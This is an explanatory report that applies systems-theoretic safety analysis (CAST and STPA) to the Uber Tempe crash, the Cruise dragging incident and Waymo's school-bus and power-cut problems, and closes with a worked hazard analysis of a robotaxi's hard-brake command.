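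The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had placed it at the bottom of the centre console and looked down toward it for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds straight. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and raised her eyes about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its log recorded no interaction at that point. Uber's policy prohibited phone use at the wheel. If she had been watching the road, she would have had two to four seconds to respond, and the NTSB concluded that she could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Because of the streetlights, Herzberg was much easier to see than the car's video suggests.

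Her own account does not explain why she did this at 45 mph, so any answer is an inference. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. The less often a machine fails, the less closely people watch it. Psychologists call this effect automation complacency and have found it in settings from air traffic control to simulated industrial plants. Her process model was probably that the car could handle this road. She did respond to alarms when she had time. Nineteen minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took the wheel three seconds later, but the final alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

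Uber's engineers held back braking because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. Their design was tolerable only if an attentive person was ready to brake, and Uber instructed operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot above the pedal. The engineers had no live measurement of whether operators actually did this. Their model of pedestrians was also wrong, although others at Uber knew that jaywalkers were common. Trainers taught operators to expect them and used motorised dummies in exercises, and operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely. The NTSB report does not explain why this knowledge never reached the software's design, so an analyst using CAST would ask the engineers.

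The managers had evidence that their model of the operators was wrong. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. They found them by reviewing cabin video, which they did infrequently and usually only after someone reported a possible breach. Nobody had reported the operator in the crash, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her video. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

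In September and October 2017, while these breaches were coming to light, the managers reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. The second person had sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. A new tablet made note-taking simpler, and with one person per car Uber could put more cars on the road. Uber's incident record may also have reassured the managers. In 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, another vehicle had hit the test car. No one at Uber had the sole job of asking what the second person had been preventing. Uber had no safety department or formal safety plan, and the head of operations, who had no background in safety management, doubled as safety manager.

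Arizona required little of companies testing self-driving cars. Under the governor's order of 1 March 2018, companies that tested cars with nobody inside had to send the state's transport department a written statement that their vehicles met some basic requirements. Companies with an operator inside did not, so Uber sent nothing. The order fits a process model in which a person in the driver's seat makes a test car as safe as an ordinary one. The state also wanted Uber's business. A University of York course on FutureLearn quotes the governor welcoming the company in December 2016 "with open arms and wide open roads", in contrast to California and its regulation.

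At the federal level, NHTSA invited developers to submit safety reports on their driving systems but did not require or evaluate the reports. Sixteen developers had submitted one by the time of the NTSB report, although California alone had issued testing permits to 62.

The city of Tempe also had some control over the crossing. Herzberg walked from a median with a decorative brick pattern that looked like a footpath and ended at a road with no crosswalk. Four signs prohibited crossing, but the two on her side of the median faced the traffic. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks and made the signs double-sided.

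### Flaws in the structure as a whole

Every other controller relied on the operator. The software left emergencies to her, as did the engineers who switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking. The managers relied on her to do the work of two people. The state required nothing of Uber because she was in the car. These seemingly separate layers of protection all depended on one person's attention, much as Ariane 5's two navigation units depended on the same program. No controller had feedback on her attention while the car was moving.

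One causal path to the crash involved hardware, software and organisation. Two sets of radar shared a frequency, so Uber's engineers switched off the car's built-in automatic emergency braking, which would probably have prevented the death. Uber's software reacted late because it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. Then, without alerting the operator, it waited a second for her to act. Managers had removed the second operator to run more cars, and they rarely looked at the video that could have shown what the remaining operator was doing.

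This path resembles the event chains that Leveson objects to, but most of its links are conditions that had lasted for months, and each was a reasonable risk only if the others were sound. Holding back the brakes was defensible with an attentive crew of two, and running with one operator was easier to defend with Volvo's automatic braking turned on. The people who made these choices worked on different problems, and no one at Uber was responsible for considering them together. Bruce Landsberg, vice chairman of the NTSB, wrote in a separate statement that Uber had dropped the second person because everything was going so well. He thought the company had been complacent, as the operator had.

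### From findings to recommendations

A CAST analysis should end with changes to the control structure at every level where it found a flaw. Uber made many such changes itself before it resumed testing in December 2018.

- The software now keeps an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and it can expect a pedestrian to cross anywhere.
- Engineers removed the one-second hold, let braking build up four times as fast, and allowed hard braking that only softens a collision.
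- Volvo's alarm and brakes stay on while Uber's software drives.
- Two people ride in each car, and a camera sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the one in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.
- A new safety department, separate from the development and testing teams, runs training and operational safety.

Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018. The new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, braked more than four seconds before it, and avoided the collision. Uber was testing its own fix on a case it already knew, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other situations. The company also cut its top testing speed from 45 mph to 25 and confined the cars to a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, which lowers the risk whether or not the software is better.

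The NTSB issued six recommendations. It asked NHTSA to make the safety reports compulsory and to evaluate them continually. It asked Arizona to require developers to apply for permission with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review each application. It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same, and Uber to finish building its safety management system, which the company expected to take until 2024. Most of these recommendations add feedback to levels of the control structure that had almost none. When the NTSB published its report, 20 months after the crash, Arizona had suspended Uber but had not changed its rules, so any other developer could still test there as Uber had.

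### Probable cause and Macrae's five domains

The NTSB has to state a probable cause, and it chose the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, which it attributed to her phone distracting her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, and said all three resulted from an inadequate safety culture. It listed Herzberg's crossing of the road and Arizona's insufficient oversight last.

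A CAST analysis draws on the same findings but doesn't rank them. The difference is limited, because the board's investigators also examined state and federal regulators, without using STAMP. They addressed all six recommendations to regulators, state officials and Uber, and where they mentioned operators, they recommended plans to monitor them and manage their inattention. These recommendations are closer to Leveson's approach than the probable cause is. CAST adds questions about why people believed what they did, which the board's report covers least. For example, the report precisely describes the braking hold and the system's failure to account for jaywalkers, but not who approved this design or on what analysis.

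In *Learning from the failure of autonomous and intelligent systems*, Carl Macrae (2021) of the University of Nottingham compared passages from the public investigation reports on the crash and grouped the patterns of failure he found into five domains of risk: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. Much of the material above fits these domains. For instance, the discarded positions are technological. The engineers did not know about jaywalkers, though their own trainers did, and this could be called epistemic, meaning that it concerns what people know.

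Such categories help an investigator notice that a report omits a whole type of cause. They are less useful for deciding what to change, because they don't identify who should have acted or what that person needed to know. Putting the single operator under "organisational" and the braking hold under "technological" would also separate two decisions that were dangerous mainly in combination. However, Macrae derived the domains from the evidence, whereas an analyst using CAST looks for control loops from the start and may overlook causes that don't fit one. Researchers have since applied eight analysis methods to this crash.

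### Does spreading the causes excuse the operator?

Critics may worry that tracing a death to seven controllers leaves nobody to blame. That worry is reasonable here, because the operator knew the rule about phones and broke it for most of an hour while supervising an experimental car on a public road. If she had been watching, Herzberg would probably have lived, even with every other flaw still in place.

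But the same is true of some of the other decisions. If Volvo's automatic braking system had been on, Herzberg would probably have lived even though the operator was watching television. The operator's act was therefore not the only one the death depended on. She stands out because she knowingly broke a rule, which makes her more culpable but does not show that her action contributed more.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several meanings of "responsibility" that this worry confuses. A person can be responsible for something as part of a role, as a ship's captain is responsible for the passengers. A person or thing can be responsible for an outcome by causing it, and a person can be responsible in the sense of being liable to punishment. CAST assigns responsibilities of the first kind and traces causes, but takes no position on punishment. It lists the operator's failure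 to watch the road among the unsafe control actions, along with those of people whose roles also required them to prevent the crash and who would otherwise go unexamined. The 18 phone violations would be useful to a court deciding whether a manager could have foreseen the danger.

The stronger reason for not stopping at blame is that punishing operators had not prevented the crash. Uber had already fired nine operators for using phones, and the next one to be distracted killed someone. The dismissals may have deterred others, and rules without consequences would surely have worked worse, but each replacement still worked alone in the same kind of car, with the same alarm that sounded too late. Leveson wants accident models to go beyond blame so that engineers learn as much as they can about all the factors.

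Only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was prosecuted for the crash. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Some scholars describe a position like Vasquez's as a moral crumple zone. The person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Machine Learning Times' *Who Is Responsible When Autonomous Systems Fail?* describes Vasquez as the "human in the loop", whose job was to make up for a system that was not always accurate, and places her case in a long history of people overestimating what machines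 can do.

Whether the operator's sentence was fair is a legal question. CAST cannot settle it, because the method has no way to weigh a distracted operator's blame against that of a manager who never checked the video. A safety engineer needs to know whether the next operator would be in the same position. At Uber, that position changed within a year, after the company rebuilt most of the control structure around its operators. Some other companies have taken the person out of the car and moved some of the work to staff in remote offices.

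## How do remote staff, managers and regulators contribute to robotaxi accidents?

A robotaxi carries passengers without a human driver. It is operated by an automated driving system, the hardware and software that do the whole driving task within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city. In Tempe, every layer of protection depended on the operator in the driver's seat. Robotaxi companies have removed that operator, but people still back up the software from a distance. They respond to queries from the car, change its code, and decide where and when it may drive.

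### The control structure of a driverless fleet

The table lists the controllers of an American robotaxi fleet, starting at the road.

| Controller | How it can act | Its sources of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Steering, brakes, questions to remote staff | Cameras, radar, lidar |
| Remote assistance staff | Answers, directions to the car, calls to emergency services | Video, sound and prompts from the car |
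| Fleet engineers | Software releases, urgent fixes | Logs, monitoring of the cars in service |
| Company managers | Areas and hours of service, staffing, recalls | Engineers' analyses, traffic citations, complaints |
| City and school authorities | Citations through the police, requests to the company | Residents, police, cameras on school buses |
| State regulators | Permits and suspensions, where the state has them | Company reports and briefings |
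| NHTSA | Investigations, recalls | Company reports, answers to its questions, the press |

The NTSB is outside this hierarchy. It investigates and recommends, but it cannot compel anyone to act.

In remote assistance, staff away from the car give it information or advice without steering it. In Leveson's terms, these staff are controllers. Their control action is often a single answer, and their process model comes from what the car sends them. They can enforce a safety constraint only if the car stays stopped until they reply and the reply is right. In the first case below, a Cruise car didn't wait. In Austin, a Waymo car waited but got a wrong answer. In San Francisco, so many Waymo cars needed answers at once that the cars helped block the streets.

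The facts come mostly from the companies, federal agencies and Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University. None of them applies STAMP to these cases, so the control structure above, the explanation of each case as a control problem and the indicators proposed at the end are this report's interpretation of their evidence.

### How a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. After the accident of 2 October 2023, it commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which came with a partly redacted technical analysis. Both exclude safety engineering practice from their scope. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines and draws safety lessons from the accident. Koopman recommends assuming that both documents show Cruise in the best possible light, because the company wanted to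 regain the trust of regulators and the public.

That evening a Cruise car with no passengers and a Nissan with a human driver waited side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane first. The software predicted that she would be gone by the time the car arrived, and the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in its lane. Oncoming traffic then stopped her in front of the Nissan. The paths the software predicted for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not account for that possibility. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, and its driver fled.

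The impact threw her into the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it. The software had been losing and regaining track of her since the Nissan hit her. It braked when it detected an obstacle ahead that it classified as possibly a person. The technical analysts calculated that the car would have avoided her completely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. It sent the braking command half a second after that point, hit her at 18.6 mph, and ran over her with its left front wheel.

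The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and moved off again about a twentieth of a second later. Its collision detection software had classified the impact as a side collision, so it began pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of another crash. The woman was underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Leaving the lane would have been a sensible response if another vehicle had sideswiped the car in traffic. The car stopped after her body held back one of the wheels until it spun, which led the software to detect that the car was not moving properly. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

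The car's process model was wrong because its feedback was poor at the point of impact. The woman was so close to the front that the bodywork hid most of her from the lidar, and the software needed good tracking just before a collision to classify it. Yet a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The car had also been tracking a pedestrian a few feet away until another car hit her and the software lost track of her. Like Uber's software in Tempe, it failed to use what it had already observed. The technical analysts found no hardware or software failure, but they conceded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

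Robotaxis had stalled in San Francisco's traffic several times, which brought bad publicity. Koopman suggests the design may have seemed right because a car that clears the lane by itself after a collision avoids that criticism. But the constraint that the car should not block the road conflicted with the constraint that it should not move while someone may be under it. The design resolved this conflict in favour of moving, in a fraction of a second and without human input.

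Remote staff could not have resolved the situation in that time. The staff, contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within five seconds, while it was still pulling over. They could see the woman on the bonnet in slightly delayed video and hear the bumps. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after any detected collision, even if it blocks traffic. A later case followed this order. In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi hit a child outside a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called 911 and only later gave the car directions to the kerb.

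### What Cruise told its own managers and the regulators

The remote contractors had seen the most of the accident, but the people above them had a much milder account of it. Twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team in San Francisco rated it a minor collision because remote assistance had described it that way. Koopman found no explanation for this description. Nobody at Cruise or among its contractors appears to have called the emergency services, though a bystander did. By 10:17 p.m., contractors at the scene had noticed that the car had moved after the crash and that there was blood and skin on the road. Cruise raised its rating to the most serious level at 11:31 p.m. A message that clearly described the dragging reached the crisis team at 3:45 the next morning. The company had a written response plan, but staff had set it aside because they thought it required too much manual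 work.

Cruise met regulators and city officials that day. By then more than 100 people at the company, including the chief executive, knew about the dragging. City officials saw the full video and discussed the dragging with Cruise. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, says that Cruise did not disclose it. The law firm's report attributes this partly to a bad internet connection and partly to Cruise's staff not raising the subject. Cruise did not play the full video in its meeting with NHTSA either. Its written reports to NHTSA, due one day and ten days after the accident, both omitted the dragging. A paralegal with little supervision had drafted them, but Koopman points to messages in which the deputy general counsel and the communications director approved a draft that left it out.

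The DMV saw the full video in mid-October and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. On 2 November Cruise reported the dragging to NHTSA and recalled 950 vehicles. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise later cut almost a quarter of its workforce.

The software, the incident team and the DMV thus all had wrong models of the crash. The software classified it as a side collision, the incident team thought it was minor, and the DMV thought the car had hit a pedestrian and stopped. The DMV had to decide whether Cruise's other cars could stay on the road, and it lacked the most important fact for that decision, which was that the car had driven off with the pedestrian underneath. Hitting her may have been bad luck, because another driver had thrown her into the car's path, but driving off with her underneath revealed a flaw that the rest of the fleet might share. Cruise kept its fleet running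 for three weeks, which its chief executive justified by calling the event extremely rare. A regulator that depends on a company for feedback can't control the company well when that feedback is incomplete.

Quinn Emanuel's lawyers wrote that the accident would not have happened if the Nissan's driver had not hit the woman. Koopman accepts this as narrowly true. It doesn't affect the analysis much, because any car in a city has to operate around other drivers' collisions. Some of Cruise's staff had called the chain of events an "insane hypothetical". A designer who rules out a situation as unreasonable assumes that it won't happen, and in this case that assumption was false.

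### Waymo's cars and Austin's school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Drivers in Texas must then stop and stay stopped. The hazard is a car moving past the bus while children may be crossing, and the loss would be a child's injury or death. No Waymo car has hit anyone in the Austin incidents.

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop for school buses and then drive on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The software had features that keep the car out of the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. On 20 August, Waymo released a new version that predicted other road users' intentions by a different method. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes computed that it was obstructing the bus and drove on to get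 out of the way. The priority features had not caused this behaviour before the update, so the danger came from the combination, as it did with the anti-theft device on the ferry.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee approved an urgent fix, and all the affected cars had it by 17 November. On 2 December Waymo's Safety Board, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, decided to file a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. Since Waymo had already updated the software, the recall required no further work on the cars.

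The incidents continued. When the Austin Independent School District wrote to Waymo on 20 November, it had counted 19 since the start of the school year. In one of them, a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation by 1 December, two weeks after the fix. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) describes another incident on 19 December, when a Waymo car moved through an opposing lane as a child was preparing to cross to the bus. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine incidents since May 2025. If any of these happened before September, the August release cannot have caused them, and Waymo had more than one problem with school buses.

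### The remote agent's "No"

NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is the main source for the best documented incident, which happened at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out on East Oltorf Street, which has two through-lanes in each direction and no median. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent remote assistance a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another driver passed the bus, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody was hurt.

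The NTSB has not determined that human error led to Waymo's illegal school bus passing, despite the title of the trade magazine School Bus Fleet's article, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The NTSB's report is preliminary, and its investigation of the probable cause is still open. The agent in Michigan was certainly wrong to answer "No", and in Leveson's terms that answer was an unsafe control action. An investigator using CAST would also ask why the answer seemed right to the agent.

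The published facts suggest several possible explanations for the agent's mistake, all of them conjecture. The three cars that overtook the bus passed between it and the Waymo car and may have blocked the view of the arms. Flashing lights can look unlit in a brief or jerky video. Seeing other drivers go past could have led the agent to think the bus was not loading. The agent may also have had little time, or little training on Texas buses. Investigators can check each of these against the video the agent saw, the workload that morning and the wording of the prompt.

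How the design uses the agent's answer matters more. The car had stopped, which was the safe state, and one remote agent's answer was enough to release it. An agent who wrongly says that the signals are active only makes the car wait, but one who wrongly says that they are inactive sends it past children. An engineer could therefore let one remote agent keep a car stopped for a bus but require more before releasing it, such as a second agent's agreement or a clear view of the retracted arm. This would leave more cars waiting behind parked buses and increase complaints about blocked streets.

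The August software flaw and the January answer led to the same hazard in different ways. Waymo's fix stopped the software from prioritizing getting out of the way over staying stopped for a bus, and the release included other improvements for school buses, but the recall report does not mention remote assistance. On 3 December, almost six weeks before the incident, NHTSA had already asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses, the criteria for letting a car proceed, and how the company changes the interface that remote staff use.

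### Who could have kept the cars away from the buses?

In its November letter, the district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were travelling to and from school, until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The hours were 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), as head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had complied or planned to. A district spokesman said that Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

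Austin's school district was responsible for the children and had better feedback than anyone else, because cameras on its buses film every car that passes. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, thinks most reports came from Austin primarily because of these cameras. In Atlanta, somebody has to see a robotaxi pass a bus and report it. But the Austin district had no authority over the cars. It could only send evidence to the police, who cited Waymo, and ask Waymo to act.

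Waymo's managers had the authority to restrict the service at short notice, and in 2026 they did so for a different flaw. According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways, so the company restricted freeway driving until it had a software remedy. Koopman lists other things the company could have done in Austin, such as putting safety drivers back in the cars or routing the cars away from school buses, whose positions are available in online tracking apps.

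Waymo's managers had an argument for keeping its cars on the road. Human drivers often pass stopped school buses, and five of the six vehicles that did so on East Oltorf Street were not Waymo's. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the company is confident its cars do better than human drivers around school buses. If that is true, removing them would put some passengers into cars that are more dangerous to children. But Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record on these violations was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Comparing Waymo with human drivers requires knowing how often its cars meet a stopped school bus, and in its December letter NHTSA asked for that number for every vehicle.

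Even if Peña is right, the comparison does not fully justify continuing. A flaw in Waymo's software is in every car until an engineer removes it, whereas one human driver passing a bus is little evidence of what the next will do. The managers also made the choice on their own, using their own figures, while the children's schools objected. Koopman asks whether such decisions should be made more transparently and involve people outside the company.

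State regulators might have taken that role. Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution, whom Blad interviewed, explains that federal law sets standards for vehicles and leaves drivers to the states, so state legislatures must deal with computerised drivers. California could suspend Cruise because the state required permits. Koopman sees no consequences from state regulators for Waymo's violations. He proposes a points system like the one for human drivers, which would force a company to stop or limit its service after repeated offences.

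NHTSA has authority over the software as a vehicle defect, but it works slowly. It opened its first investigation on 17 October 2025 after a media report about a bus in Atlanta. On 6 November 2026 it opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked. According to NHTSA, most of the incidents identified in its first investigation came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating its cars. Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

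Both statements can be true. The period after the fix was much longer than the two months before it, so most incidents could have happened after it even if the fix had lowered the rate. Only about four of the at least two dozen incidents in Austin's January figures came after the update, so NHTSA must be counting later incidents, incidents elsewhere, or both. Waymo's claim is also limited, because citations depend on a camera or a witness and the months since March include the school summer holiday. The NTSB's investigation should provide more information about the causes. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the agency has since added an incident of 25 March 2026.

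### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco affected as many as 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city, and Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025) confirms that remote assistance was part of the problem. The company's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm before the car goes. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many sent requests at about the same time that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and brought the cars back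 to their depots in waves.

A sudden rise in questions from cars can quickly overwhelm remote agents. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one question every two hours, and each answer takes 30 seconds. One agent can answer 120 questions an hour, so five agents can handle the 500 that arrive. If a power cut makes every car ask once every five minutes, 12,000 questions arrive each hour and the company needs 100 agents. With only ten on duty, 10,800 questions an hour would go unanswered, and in practice most of the cars would stand still.

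Remote staff are a shared backup, so they protect the fleet only while the cars need help at different times. Waymo's cars all run the same software, as Ariane 5's two navigation units did, and that Saturday they all encountered traffic lights that were out. An analysis of one car would show only a cautious and reasonable request for help. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law school centre for internet research, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, which may be hard to clear if remote staff handle each car separately.

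The stalled cars do not appear to have injured anyone, but they could have blocked an ambulance or fire engine. Waymo said it would update the software so that cars cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out, and would improve its emergency procedures. If cars ask remote staff fewer questions, the queue will be shorter, but staff will also have fewer chances to correct the software. The change is safe only if their answers rarely corrected it.

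### Drift toward higher risk

Rasmussen and Leveson both describe organisations that gradually become more dangerous through changes that each seem sensible to the people making them. Safety researchers call this drift. Leveson observes that accidents usually follow a change in the system or its surroundings, and that risk rises when the change invalidates an assumption the design relied on.

Waymo's confirmation requests are an example. The company set them up as a precaution in its early deployment, according to IoT Insider, and presumably had far fewer cars to answer then. Adding cars was enough to make this arrangement inadequate, even if nobody made a bad decision. More growth is likely, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) links to reports that Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000.

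The wish not to obstruct traffic recurs in all three cases. It may have influenced Cruise's immediate pull-over, and it is the reason for both the feature that moved Waymo's cars past school buses and the new instructions for dark junctions. Blocked streets produce complaints the same day, but a car that moves when it should have waited usually causes no harm, so the company gets much weaker feedback about that risk. Managers who respond to this feedback will tend to make the cars less likely to stop.

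### Leading indicators

Companies often track safety by counting crashes, injuries or leaks. These are lagging indicators, because they record harm or a loss of control that has already happened. A leading indicator should give earlier warning. Leveson proposes listing the assumptions on which a design's safety depends and monitoring whether each still holds. Checking for changes in the catalyst's composition, she suggests, would have warned Shell of the growing danger at its Moerdijk plant, whereas counting leaks would not have revealed it. The changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell plants, though none had ended in an explosion.

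The robotaxi cases each suggest one such indicator. None of them comes from Leveson or the companies.

- **Cruise.** The design assumed that after a collision the software knows where any pedestrian is. Engineers could count how often, in simulations, staged tests and minor collisions, a tracked pedestrian disappears close to the car or the software's classification of an impact disagrees with the video. Any such case would be a reason to switch off automatic movement after a collision.
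- **Austin.** Waymo assumed that a car that has stopped for a school bus stays there until the arm is back in. The indicator is the share of stops that end too early, counted separately for each software release and checked against footage from the buses.
- **San Francisco.** Waymo's staffing assumed that cars ask for help at different times. The company could regularly simulate a power cut over part of the city, and compare the number of questions per minute with the number its staff on duty can answer.

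The Austin indicator monitors the safety constraint rather than a particular cause, so it would register a car that moved because of its software as well as one that moved because of an agent's answer. The objection that anyone can choose the right indicator after the accident is partly fair, since few people would have foreseen that a new prediction method would make a car treat itself as an obstacle to a bus. But the Austin indicator does not require anyone to foresee this.

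Monitoring also has to lead to action. Waymo's monitoring detected the first case on 22 September, and eight weeks passed before every car had the fix. If the company had agreed beforehand to suspend service near schools when early departures rose, the school district would not have needed to ask for a suspension.

Getting the list of assumptions is the harder problem. Leveson takes it from the hazard analysis engineers do while designing the system, so that analysis has to cover remote staff and managers as well as the car.

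## How are a driverless car's hazards found before it crashes?

In the four steps of an STPA, engineers name the outcomes they want to prevent, diagram who controls what, look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, and work out how each command could come about. It helps to start while the car is still a concept, because design decisions become expensive to reverse. Leveson and Thomas cite a 1984 estimate that engineers make 70 to 90% of safety-related design decisions during concept development.

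One command can illustrate all four steps. Suppose a robotaxi's driving software can order the brakes to slow the car at 7 m/s², the limit that Uber's software had in Tempe. The robotaxi and its figures are invented, but some of its faults resemble ones that real cars have had.

### Losses, hazards and constraints

The first step is to decide which losses to prevent. For a road vehicle, *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) starts with death or serious injury (L-1) and damage to the vehicle or to objects outside it (L-2), and lists failed journeys and dissatisfied customers as possible additions. This section needs only the first two.

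The analyst then states each hazard in three parts: the system, the condition to prevent, and the losses it can lead to. Reversing the condition gives the safety constraint.

| Hazard | Safety constraint |
|---|---|
| H-1: The car is closer to a person or object in its path than the distance it needs to stop [L-1, L-2] | The car must always be able to stop before it reaches a person or object in its path |
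| H-2: The car slows too sharply for the vehicle behind it to stop in time [L-1, L-2] | The car must not slow more sharply than the vehicle behind it can match |
| H-3: The car exposes its passengers to forces that can injure them [L-1] | The car must keep the forces on its passengers below the level that injures |

The third hazard comes from *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA* (Sharma, Flores and colleagues, 2019), which analyses automatic emergency braking on a driverless car. It counts a sudden stop that hurts passengers as an accident, even if the car hits nothing.

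A constraint can also limit the harm once a hazard exists. If someone steps out two metres in front of the car, no braking will prevent H-1. The list therefore needs a fourth constraint, which requires a car that can no longer stop in time to slow down as much as it can before the impact. Uber's software in Tempe instead braked hard only if that would prevent the collision.

Beginners often word hazards in ways that spoil the later steps. "The car is moving" describes a state that can lead to an accident, but a car has to move. "Brake failure" is a cause, and an analyst who lists it as a hazard is less likely to look for accidents in which the brakes work. "The car drives unsafely" doesn't define "unsafely", which the hazard list has to do.

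The list of hazards also limits what the later steps can find. Thomas (2013) analyzes a train-door controller in his doctoral thesis, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*. He marks doors that stay shut at an ordinary stop as not hazardous, and notes that this would change if the listed hazards covered inconvenience to passengers. Similarly, none of the three hazards above covers a robotaxi standing still in a busy street, so engineers working from this list would miss the jam that Waymo's cars helped cause in San Francisco until someone added a hazard for it.

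### Drawing the control structure

In the second step, the analyst draws the controllers in order of authority. Leveson and Thomas first identify each controller's responsibilities, then the information it needs to carry them out, and finally the feedback that could supply that information.

| Controller | Responsibility | What its process model must contain | Possible feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
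| Fleet managers | Set service areas and maintenance intervals | How fast sensors and brakes degrade where the cars drive | Technicians' reports, measurements from the cars |
| Technicians | Keep sensors clean and brakes in order | The condition of each car | Inspections, fault records |
| Driving software | Order braking in time, and no harder than necessary | Objects ahead, vehicles behind, speed, stopping distance | Cameras, radar, lidar, measured deceleration |
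| Brake controller | Slow the car as ordered | Brake pressure, wheel speed | Pressure and wheel-speed sensors |

Working across the rows can expose a gap before anyone has looked for dangerous commands. For example, software needs data on vehicles behind the car to meet the H-2 constraint, so emergency braking that uses only forward-facing sensors cannot meet it.

A common mistake is to draw the car's parts instead. An engineer who starts from the wiring diagram will connect the lidar to a computer and the computer to the brake unit, but leave out the fleet managers because no cable runs to them. Leveson and Thomas advise labelling arrows by the information they carry, such as "hard-brake command", rather than by hardware, such as "shared bus" or "single board computer". An arrow also does not imply obedience. The arrow from managers to technicians shows only that managers can set a cleaning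 interval, and engineers consider in the later steps whether technicians keep to it.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

In the third step, analysts ask how each control action in the diagram could lead to a hazard. Leveson and Thomas say the list of four kinds of unsafe control action is provably complete.

| Way of being unsafe | Hard-brake example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The driving software does not give the hard-brake command when a pedestrian is in the car's path and only hard braking can stop the car in time [H-1] |
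| Given | The driving software gives the hard-brake command when the lane is clear and a vehicle is close behind [H-2] |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The driving software gives the hard-brake command more than half a second after a pedestrian enters the car's path [H-1] |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The driving software stops giving the hard-brake command before the car has halted, while the pedestrian is still in its path [H-1] |

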